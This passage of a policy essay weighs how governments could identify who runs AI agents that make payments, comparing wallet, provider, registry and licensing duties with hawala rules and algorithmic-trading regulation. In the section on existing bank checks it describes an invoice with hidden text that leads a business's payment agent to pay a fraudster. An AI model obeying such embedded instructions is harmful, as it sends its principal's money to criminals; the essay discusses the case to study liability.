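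Criminals can also choose a different token. According to FATF, after one issuer froze more than $29 million linked to a Cambodian financial conglomerate, the conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. But such a token is useful only if others accept it, and a data seller may well refuse money from an issuer known for laundering. Pressure on the large stablecoins could therefore still make anonymous trade less convenient.

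### Wallet services

Wallet companies that hold customers' keys are VASPs and have to identify their customers. FATF doesn't count a company as a VASP for making a wallet app or a device for storing keys, unless it also does something like exchanging tokens for users. Some wallet apps offer token swaps, which may bring their makers under the rules.

A company that only supplies wallet software may still record a user's email address, device type and internet address. The police could ask for those records, but the company has no duty to verify a name and may keep very little. An operator can also create a key with free software and no account. Asking wallet makers to check identities would therefore catch people who want a convenient app more often than those who want to hide.

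### Hosting and model providers

Hawala has no real equivalent of the companies that run the computers behind an AI agent. A landlord knows who rents the shop but doesn't see the hawaladar's daily work. A company that provides an AI model over the internet receives the instructions and the AI agent's requests, so it may be able to see that a customer's software is forwarding money for strangers. It also knows which account made the requests and how the customer paid.

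These companies generally don't have to identify their customers the way banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities, mainly to stop hackers from using American servers. Some model companies check identities voluntarily. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use certain models through its developer interface.

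A hosting company usually sees less than a model company. It has an account, a payment and some technical logs, but encryption may hide what the AI agent is doing. If the server ran for only ten minutes, the logs may be gone before anyone asks for them. The payment is often a better lead. If the customer paid by card, his bank knows who he is, but if he paid from the same self-hosted wallet, the payment only leads back to that wallet.

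An operator also doesn't need either company, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, with no provider to watch the requests. FATF warns that criminals who combine such models with their own hardware can avoid the safeguards of commercial AI platforms. How well model companies' checks work therefore depends on how much better their models are than the free ones. Forwarding payments is simple, so a free model would probably be good enough.

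### Merchants

The seller is the only party an AI agent must deal with to buy something. If the seller ships goods, the delivery address may be the best clue in the transaction to who runs the agent. A seller of data may have only a wallet address and a server's IP address to go on.

Ordinary merchants don't have to identify customers for anti-money-laundering purposes. There are exceptions, such as dealers in gold and jewels who accept large cash payments, and American businesses must report anyone who pays them more than $10,000 in cash. Sanctions laws also apply to merchants, but a data seller that doesn't know a customer's name can't check it against a sanctions list, and a seller charging a tenth of a cent per sale can't afford to find it out.

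Merchants could still end up doing much of the checking out of self-interest. A shop that loses money to fraud has a good reason to turn away unknown software, although a seller of cheap data has already been paid and gains nothing by asking who is behind an agent. According to Clifford Chance, some participants at the June roundtable expected shops, not consumers, to decide which AI agents may buy from them, while others proposed registers of verified AI agents. Participants also saw a risk that large merchants could use that decision to favour their own AI agents; the checks might then mostly exclude competitors instead of identifying operators.

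An operator who buys USDC with a bank card, rents a server in his own name and orders headphones to his home leaves three leads to his identity. If he earns his USDC instead of buying it, runs a free model at home and buys only data, he may leave none with a firm that has to identify its customers. His chance of staying anonymous depends on what he needs from other companies, much as a hawaladar's depends on whether he needs a bank.

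### When the name belongs to somebody else

A verified name may not belong to the person in control, as with Harbour Foods' nominee finance chief. A person can likewise open an exchange account or rent a server for somebody else who runs the AI agent.

In July 2025 an American court sentenced Christina Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. She had kept dozens of computers in her Arizona home for North Korean IT workers, who had obtained remote jobs at more than 300 American companies under the names of real Americans. Those Americans had their identities stolen, whereas a nominee agrees to lend his name, but in both cases the company sees the wrong person. An exchange that looks at a passport once can be mistaken about who its customer is, since employers can be mistaken about somebody they talk to every week.

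An anonymous operator can probably hide behind a nominee more easily with an AI agent than with a hawala shop. Someone who fronts for a hawala shop has to stand behind the counter, answer inspectors and know something about the trade. The UAE makes fronting harder by requiring the registered person to run the business himself. A nominee for an AI agent only has to pass an identity check, after which the software does the work. The nominee may not know what the software does, and the real operator could recruit a different nominee for each account.

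Firms can look for signs that someone other than the named customer is in charge. FATF's list of warning signs includes transfers that seem to come from different people but use the same devices or internet connections. This sign is ambiguous for AI agents, because a legitimate platform may run a thousand customers' agents from the same servers. A firm would have to ask the platform which customer is behind each agent, and customers may have given the platform nominees' names too.

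Even so, a nominee's name is more useful than a blockchain address alone, because the police can ask the nominee who recruited him, who paid him and who had the password. Identity checks therefore give investigators a witness even when they don't identify the culprit, provided that the nominee lives somewhere the police can reach and has met or dealt directly with the person he fronts for.

### Should anyone be allowed to pay anonymously?

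People have good reasons to pay anonymously. Payments can reveal an illness, a religion or a political cause, and a woman who has left a violent husband may not want a record of where she shops. Cash has always kept such payments private. One concern at the roundtable was that the internet's privacy norms clash with the identification that banks require.

Identification is also more intrusive on a public blockchain than at a bank. If a data seller learns the name behind an address, it can look up every other payment that address has made or received. A law firm's AI agent might buy court records, medical papers and a company's accounts in one afternoon, and anyone who knew whose wallet it was could guess what case the firm was preparing. Using a new address for each task would help, but the same practice makes criminals hard to trace.

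Collecting identities creates its own dangers. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support staff to copy the records of almost 70,000 customers, including home addresses, account balances and images of identity documents. A leaked address can put someone with a large crypto balance in physical danger, since kidnappers have targeted crypto owners. If a rule made every data seller keep copies of passports, those copies could leak from many more places.

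The argument for allowing anonymity is strongest for small payments, where identity checks would seem out of proportion to the amount. FATF doesn't require identity verification for most one-off transfers below $1,000, and the average x402 payment is about 26 cents.

Software weakens this argument, though, because it can make far more small payments than a person can by hand. An AI agent could send a dollar from each of 1,000 wallets every minute and move $1.4 million in a day. Limits on each payment or each wallet wouldn't stop that. A limit on each person might, but someone would have to know which wallets belong to the same person, so the exemption for small sums needs some of the identification it was meant to avoid. A credential could perhaps prove that its holder has only one allowance without revealing a name, if enough sellers asked for it.

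Small sums can also do serious harm. One of FATF's warning signs for terrorist financing is a series of donations, often of $100 or more, to wallets that change frequently. Anonymity hurts ordinary customers too, because if an unknown operator's AI agent keeps the $100 it was given to forward, the sender has nobody to sue.

A common compromise is to let a regulated firm know the payer's identity and release it only to an authority with a legal right to ask. The merchant sees a token or an address, as it does when someone pays by card. This addresses most concerns about nosy sellers. It doesn't help a dissident whose own government can request the identity, and it leaves a database that someone could bribe an employee to copy.

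These reasons for anonymity are much stronger for people who spend their own money than for an operator who takes money from strangers and passes it on. The hawaladar in Dubai may have wanted privacy too, but he offered a service to the public and held other people's wages. An operator whose AI agent does the same has no better claim to anonymity, even if the technology makes it easier. But the two kinds of payment can look identical on the blockchain, so any rule strict enough to expose operators who handle other people's money will also expose some people who only wanted to buy a shipping report privately.

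## Which duties could be imposed, on whom, and at what cost?

A government that wants to know who is behind AI agents' payments has at least five options. They range from relying on the customer checks that banks already do to forbidding payments by any AI agent whose operator has no licence. Each option has a rough counterpart in how governments have treated hawala.

| Option | Who carries the duty | Closest hawala measure |
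|---|---|---|
| Rely on existing customer checks | Banks and other firms that already have it | Pakistan's effort to draw migrants to banks, which already knew their customers |
| Link every AI agent to a verified principal | Banks, wallet firms and payment companies | The UAE's rule that banks inspect a hawaladar's certificate |
| Make providers list and monitor their AI agents | Companies that offer AI agents to customers | The provider's list of payout agents |
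| Keep a registry of AI agents | Whoever runs the registry, and the operators who sign up | FinCEN's register of money businesses |
| License operators and forbid the rest | Every operator | Licensing, with prison for unlicensed brokers |

A country could combine several of these duties. None is much use unless honest operators join and someone can identify the operators who don't. The rules also have to work when a counterparty is abroad, and they shouldn't cost small users more than their payments are worth.

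### What officials have asked for so far

Officials have defined the problem more clearly than the remedy. In their April 2026 note for the International Monetary Fund, Davidovic and Tourpe want regulators to "consider the implications" of moving from know-your-customer to know-your-agent requirements, under which AI agents would have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. Davidovic and Tourpe say they are not making prescriptive proposals, and their views aren't necessarily those of the IMF.

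Sheldon Mills led a review for the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), drawing on 140 written submissions. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) recommends that the FCA consider minimum conditions for AI agents that act for consumers. These would include a valid instruction, a verifiable mandate that the consumer can revoke, and a link to an identity. Mills wants the FCA to build on existing rules instead of creating a new regime. In October, the FCA's chief data officer set out the regulator's plan for a framework in a speech, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026).

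The FCA's November guidance leaves financial firms to work out how to recognise an AI agent. According to Albu, firms must also show that they understand how much autonomy their own systems have and which controls would work under stress. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) reports that consumers may approve each transaction or let an AI agent act within preset limits. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" where firms, technology companies and policymakers will discuss what comes next.

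Singapore's model framework for AI agents is guidance for organisations that deploy them. As Davidovic and Tourpe summarise it, an organisation should assess the risks in advance, limit an AI agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and decide when a human must approve its actions. An organisation that did all this would know which of its staff were answerable for an AI agent, but a bank or data seller on the other side of the payment still might not know who they were.

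At a US House Financial Services Committee hearing on 2 September 2026, lawmakers pressed Circle, the issuer of USDC, on which identity controls apply when software starts a transaction, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). Circle's Heath Tarbert told them that AI agents need programmable payment systems that run around the clock.

PYMNTS's *Regulators Converge on Twin Compliance Challenges From AI Agents* (2026) reports that financial officials on opposite sides of the world raised the same two problems on 16 November: how to keep institutions accountable for the AI agents they deploy, and how an institution can tell whether a customer's AI agent has authority to move money. Identifying the customer is a slightly different problem, which officials may assume banks have already solved.

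### Rely on the checks that banks already do

The argument for adding no new duties is that a bank has already identified the account holder. The trade body UK Finance (2025) argues that new regulation and guidance "should not be introduced prematurely" and should address specific points of real uncertainty. Honest users have no new scheme to join and pay nothing extra. Most countries already require banks to check their customers, so this approach also covers many counterparties abroad.

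It can also handle large numbers of transactions. Mills reports that Alipay, the Chinese payment app, processed 120 million transactions initiated by AI agents in a single week in February 2026. That is more than half the number of x402 payments that Hodge counted in well over a year, few of which seemed to come from AI agents. Alipay handles the largest known flow of payments by AI agents, and Chinese rules require it to verify its account holders.

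Self-hosted wallets are the gap in customer checks, because no bank has verified who holds them. But by Hodge's estimate, AI agents move less through x402 in a month than some single remittance shops handle in a day, so waiting does little harm at present. Still, governments that wait for a scandal may have to write rules for AI agents as hastily as FATF wrote its hawala rule. Mills similarly argues that without a clear framework, accountability problems may appear before people have got used to delegating.

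Existing rules also leave a problem at the banks themselves. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* illustrates this with a small business owner who lets an AI agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster.

British law has two routes to a refund, and neither clearly applies here. Banks must refund payments that the customer didn't authorise, but this owner authorised the AI agent to pay invoices. Since October 2024, customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster can also claim a refund, but the rules define the fraud as deceiving a consumer, and in this case the fraudster deceived the agent.

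Uncertainty about losses matters for identification even in this example, where everybody knows whose account it was, because it affects what people disclose. Mills expects a firm that can't tell who would bear a loss to demand its own confirmation from the human at every step. A customer who finds that tiresome might give the AI agent his password. The bank would still know who its customer was, but not that software was giving the instructions.

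### Make banks and wallet firms link each AI agent to a person

A stricter rule would require a bank or wallet firm to record every AI agent it serves and the verified person or company behind it. For example, a customer might add a shopping agent in the bank's app and set a limit of $300 a month. The bank would give the agent its own key, and every payment made with that key would carry a label. If the agent tried to spend $400, the bank would refuse.

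Gorelov's argument that American law may already require such a link supports this approach, and the IMF note supports it more tentatively. A participant at the June roundtable proposed a version in which the AI agent needs no legal identity of its own because a human issues it a signed credential. Clifford Chance notes that this would work even for AI agents that exist only briefly.

Requiring banks to link each AI agent to a verified principal would add little to what an investigator can find out about a shopper using his own bank account, because the bank already knows his name and would learn only which software he used. The rule would help investigators much more with pooled accounts. In the earlier example, a platform held money for 1,000 small businesses and its bank could see only the platform. Under this rule, the platform would have to identify customer 612 or lose its account.

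Whether customers would declare their AI agents depends on what they got in return. Hawaladars who registered had to do paperwork and sometimes lost their bank accounts. A bank could offer its customers more by promising to refund mistakes made by declared AI agents, but not payments made by undeclared agents using the customer's password. Customers would then have a reason to declare an AI agent even if nobody could catch them hiding it.

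The bank would find it hard to detect undeclared AI agents. It might notice that a customer makes 30 payments in a minute, but an accounting program can do the same, and an AI agent's purchase of one pair of headphones looks like a person's. Banks' current fraud systems treat automated behaviour as suspicious. Roundtable participants pointed out that these systems will raise false alarms about legitimate automated payments, and knew of no satisfactory solution.

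Banks might respond by refusing AI agents altogether, as some did with hawaladars. They could justify this by citing the FCA's guidance to weigh the liabilities that accepting such payments could create. A bank with few such customers would lose little by refusing them. Refusals could push honest operators towards self-hosted wallets, where this rule doesn't apply because there is no firm to record the link.

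Whether foreign payments carried the label would depend on how they were sent. Visa or Mastercard could require the same label from every bank that issues their cards, in any country. A British rule for bank transfers would bind only British banks, so a foreign bank could still send payments without the label. The British bank receiving them could reject those payments, but it couldn't tell which ones came from AI agents.

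### Make providers answer for their AI agents

FATF lets a money transfer company keep a list of its payout agents, so agents such as corner shops don't have to register separately. A country could similarly require a company that offers AI agents to register once, list and monitor those agents, and give the supervisor access to the list.

The list would need some changes. A grocery that pays out remittances stays at one address for years, whereas a company could start 10,000 copies of an AI agent in the morning and delete them by night. Listing the copies would be pointless. It would make more sense to list each customer's authority, as in this invented entry:

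| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | No. 612, a bakery, verified on 3 March |
| Key the AI agent signs with | Key ending 7F2A |
| Limit | $2,000 a month, to approved suppliers |
| In force | 4 March to 4 September |
| Software | The provider's purchasing AI agent, with the version used on each date |
| Last review | 1 June |

A list of AI agents that place orders needs to include the customer's name. A list of payout agents can leave customers out because each shop questions them and keeps its own records, but an AI agent isn't a separate business with a duty to do so.

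The roundtable suggested that an unregulated operator could work through a regulated company. A developer with a purchasing tool could pay to use a licensed company's compliance department instead of building one. Large companies would probably join a register, because they need banks and card networks to deal with them. Someone who runs an AI agent on his own laptop has no provider and would not appear on any register.

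A dishonest provider is a more serious problem, since it would write the list that the supervisor relies on. Even an honest provider earns money from the customers it is supposed to question. A supervisor would need separate figures to check the list against, like the bank reports that exposed the Australian dealer. The provider's bank knows how much money left the provider's accounts, and the company that supplies the AI model knows how much the provider used it. If a provider listed 50 customers but its payments and model bills suggested thousands, the supervisor would have a reason to visit.

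The list would be weakest across borders. FATF's rule on who may see a list of payout agents depends on where those agents operate. A shop in Peshawar has a clear location, but an AI agent may run on a server in Ireland for a customer in Kenya who is buying data in Brazil. Clifford Chance's notes describe payments by AI agents as "natively jurisdiction-blind", while all the rules under discussion were national. Countries would have to agree on a test for where an AI agent operates, such as where the customer lives, and a provider could still choose a country that hadn't adopted it.

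### Keep a registry of AI agents

Mills observes that Britain has no registry of AI agent operators. When an AI agent applies for a product or starts a payment, it has no verified identity, and the firm can't tell it from an impostor. He thinks an agent's identity should be "a distinct registered entity" linked to a human's digital identity. That would make it possible to trace the agent's actions to a person and hold those actions to the same standard as human decisions.

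Davidovic and Tourpe would leave more of the work to industry. They advise payment networks to build global registries that verify identities, score reputations and monitor for fraud. Some roundtable participants also favoured registries of verified AI agents. Others expected a certification scheme like the security standard that shops must meet to accept cards. An uncertified agent could still operate, but few merchants would accept it.

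An industry registry has two advantages. A card network can apply one set of conditions in many countries, and merchants can refuse unregistered agents, which gives operators a reason to join. The disadvantage is that each network may want its own registry. Mills found that companies were already developing two separate families of standards, one for shopping and payments and one for identity inside businesses, and that these don't work together. This burdens small firms disproportionately, because they have to satisfy several schemes. Revocation also differs between platforms, so a customer who cancels an AI agent's authority in one registry may leave it valid in another.

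A public registry could avoid the duplication if nearly everyone used it. Mills cites Estonia, where 99% of citizens have a digital identity, and India, where 99.9% of adults do, as successes, and attributes the schemes' usefulness to that near-universal uptake. Those schemes identify people when they vote, see doctors or open bank accounts, so almost everyone has a reason to enrol. An operator whose AI agent buys shipping data for a tenth of a cent has much less reason to register it. Hawala registers that offer few benefits for joining have attracted only 4 to 26 names.

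FinCEN can use its register to find unregistered brokers, because a bank's report names a shop that FinCEN can look up. An unlisted wallet address would give investigators no such lead. The address might belong to a criminal, a careless hobbyist or no AI agent at all, and an operator can create millions of addresses in seconds. A registry would therefore help sellers recognise AI agents whose operators want them recognised, but it would do little to find the others.

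To protect users' privacy, the registry could tell sellers only that an entry is valid and disclose the user's name only to the authorities. The registry would then need staff, security and a procedure for false entries, which a cheap voluntary list wouldn't have.

### License every operator and forbid the rest

Licensing would create an offence that is simple to prove. A prosecutor would have to show only that the operator had no licence and that their AI agent made a payment, not that the money was linked to crime. Banks and merchants could ask operators for a certificate, as UAE banks do with hawaladars.

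The licensing rule would cover too many people. Operators who forward strangers' money generally need a licence or registration already, as do many platforms that hold their customers' funds. The new rule would mostly add people who spend their own money, such as the developer who buys shipping data. Licensing them would be like making the construction worker in Dubai get a licence before sending his wages home, which no hawala rule has ever required.

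Officials support only the narrower version. According to Albu, the FCA says it has powers to intervene when someone offers regulated services without authorisation and will use them if necessary. That applies to a business with customers. Mills prefers existing rules, which also suggests little support for a general licence for anyone who runs an AI agent.

If people needed a licence to run AI agents that move money, companies with compliance departments would apply, while honest hobbyists might stop using agents or ignore the law. Criminals would carry on without one, and their payments would look the same as before. The authorities would mostly catch people who had described their software honestly. Operators abroad could go on paying domestic sellers unless every seller checked for a licence.

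Exempting small users would make the licensing requirement less absurd, and one roundtable participant asked for regulatory relief for early-stage and low-volume businesses. But as with any exemption for small payments, the supervisor would have to know which wallets belonged to the same person, and the licence was supposed to provide that information.

Roundtable participants also discussed insurance and deposits for higher-value payments. An operator who had put down a $5,000 deposit would have something to lose, and a victim could claim from the deposit without finding him. This could protect the people he deals with even if he stayed anonymous, but it would not help an investigator identify him.

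### What would a small user pay?

Suppose the developer spends $20 a month through his AI agent. That is $240 a year, or about 920 payments at 26 cents each. The prices below are invented, but the differences between them would remain even if the assumptions changed quite a lot.

| Option | Assumed charge | Cost in the first year | Share of his spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing checks only | Nothing new | $0 | 0% |
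| His wallet firm links the AI agent to him | One identity check at $2 | $2 | Under 1% |
| A provider lists his AI agent | $1 a month | $12 | 5% |
| A registry lists his AI agent | A $2 check and a $10 fee | $12 | 5% |
| Twelve sellers each check him | Twelve checks at $2 | $24 | 10% |
| He needs a licence | A $500 fee, without a lawyer | $500 | Over 200% |

Who does the check, and how often, matters more than the price of one check. A wallet firm can verify the person behind an agent once and vouch for him 920 times. If each seller has to verify him, he pays repeatedly for the same check, and 12 companies hold a copy of his passport. Sellers would also struggle to absorb the cost, since a $2 check uses up the revenue from about eight average payments.

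Assuming a licence costs $500 favours the licensing option, because the model law on which many American states base their money transmitter licences requires a net worth of at least $100,000 and a bond of at least $100,000. Lawmakers designed those requirements to protect customers whose money a company holds, and the developer has no customers. A government that licensed people like him would need a much lighter licence, which would be close to a registry with penalties.

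Firms would have to pay for more than the identity check. Addleshaw Goddard concludes from the Mills Review that they will need audit systems that record the customer, the AI agent, the mandate in force, the data relied on, the instruction or reasoning followed, the action, the result and any complaint. This seems reasonable when an agent buys a $900 flight, but when it buys data for a tenth of a cent, the log could easily cost more than the data.

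Such costs can determine which operators survive. Participants at the roundtable noted that an AI agent is worth running only if it produces more value than it costs, and that competition suffers if only large platforms can afford one. A fixed annual cost of $50,000 is 5 cents per customer for a platform with a million customers and $50 per customer for one with a thousand. The smaller platform may be just as careful, but it would have to charge its customers more or close.

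For most small users, a duty on the wallet firm or provider therefore looks better than one on the operator or seller. A country could require a full audit record only for larger sums and accept a name, a key and a limit for the rest. Users could still comply at no cost and remain unidentified by using a self-hosted wallet.

### Is algorithmic trading a better precedent?

Participants at the June roundtable pointed instead to the regulation of algorithmic trading, which Clifford Chance's notes call "the closest existing regulatory precedent". The remark came up in a discussion of corporate treasuries, and the notes don't mention hawala, so participants weren't claiming to have compared the two models. Still, algorithmic trading strongly resembles the use of AI agents to move money. In both, software sends financial instructions faster than a person can review them, and the law has to make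 someone responsible for the result.

Since January 2018, European Union rules have required a firm that trades by algorithm to notify both its own regulator and the trading venue's regulator, test its software, set limits and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders in an emergency. Trading venues must be able to identify which orders algorithms generate and, for each one, the algorithm used and the person responsible.

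Suppose a pension fund asks a broker to sell shares, and the broker's software decides how to split the order. The records for each piece identify the client (the fund), the exchange member (the broker), and the algorithm that executed it. The order message may contain only short codes, and the broker files their meanings with the exchange. A regulator can then find out that the pension fund is selling without other traders learning it.

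When clients send orders from their own software through a broker's connection, the broker must check that each client is suitable, apply limits before orders reach the market, and monitor what the client does. The exchange doesn't have to know every client's programmer, because it can hold the broker, as its member, to the rules.

#### India's rules for small traders

India has dealt with a problem closer to that of AI agents, because many of its algorithmic traders are private individuals. In February 2025 the country's securities regulator, SEBI, issued a circular on their use of algorithms. It works roughly as follows:

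1. A company that sells trading algorithms has to enrol with the stock exchange, and a broker has to vet the company before working with it.
2. The broker obtains the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers.
3. The exchange assigns an identifier, which goes on the algorithm's orders.
4. The customer's software connects with a key specific to that customer and from a fixed internet address that the broker has approved.
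5. The broker handles complaints and answers for the service.

SEBI's circular treats the broker as the principal and the algorithm company as its legal agent. This arrangement closely resembles the one between a money transfer provider and its payout agents, and it suggests that a supervisor could make payment companies responsible for the AI agents they admit.

People who write their own algorithms face lighter rules. They must register an algorithm through their broker only if it exceeds ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. They may also use a registered algorithm for close family. A speed threshold makes sense in a market, where a burst of orders can disturb prices. It would work less well for identifying payers, because an AI agent could send a criminal one large payment an hour and stay far below the threshold.

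#### Why the tags work on an exchange

An exchange can enforce tagging because only its members can send it orders, so a trader who dislikes the tags can't reach the same exchange by another route. The exchange can reject an order without a valid tag, fine a member whose tags are wrong, and expel one that keeps breaking the rules, which is expensive for a broker.

The case of Navinder Sarao shows what identifying customers achieves. He traded American futures from his parents' house in west London and used software to place large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the "flash crash" in May 2010. Like the hidden operator of an AI agent, he was one man with a computer, but his orders reached the exchange through a broker that knew him, and the exchange had questioned him about his trading before the crash. Knowing who he was didn't make the rest of the case quick, and the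 authorities took until 2015 to charge him.

Card networks and bank payment systems are closed in much the same way. A card payment needs a bank that belongs to the network, and the network could require that bank to label payments by AI agents and take responsibility for the label's accuracy. Algorithmic trading is therefore a better precedent than hawala for Harbour Foods' treasury AI agent. The company uses a licensed bank, and a tag could link each payment to an approved piece of software and the officer in charge of it.

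Public blockchains have no comparable membership. Anyone who can produce a valid signature and pay the fee can submit a transfer, with or without a tag, and a facilitator may pay the fee for them. Davidovic and Tourpe make a similar point about emergency stops. In algorithmic trading, they note, these stops rely on regulated intermediaries, central control and clear institutional accountability. They think AI agents that work across platforms may weaken all three.

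The tags also depend on identity checks done by someone else. A trading record can identify the client company correctly without revealing its secret owner, because European and Indian brokers learn about owners through the same kind of customer due diligence as banks and hawaladars. If Harbour Foods' owner hid behind a nominee, even a correctly tagged payment would be traced to the nominee.
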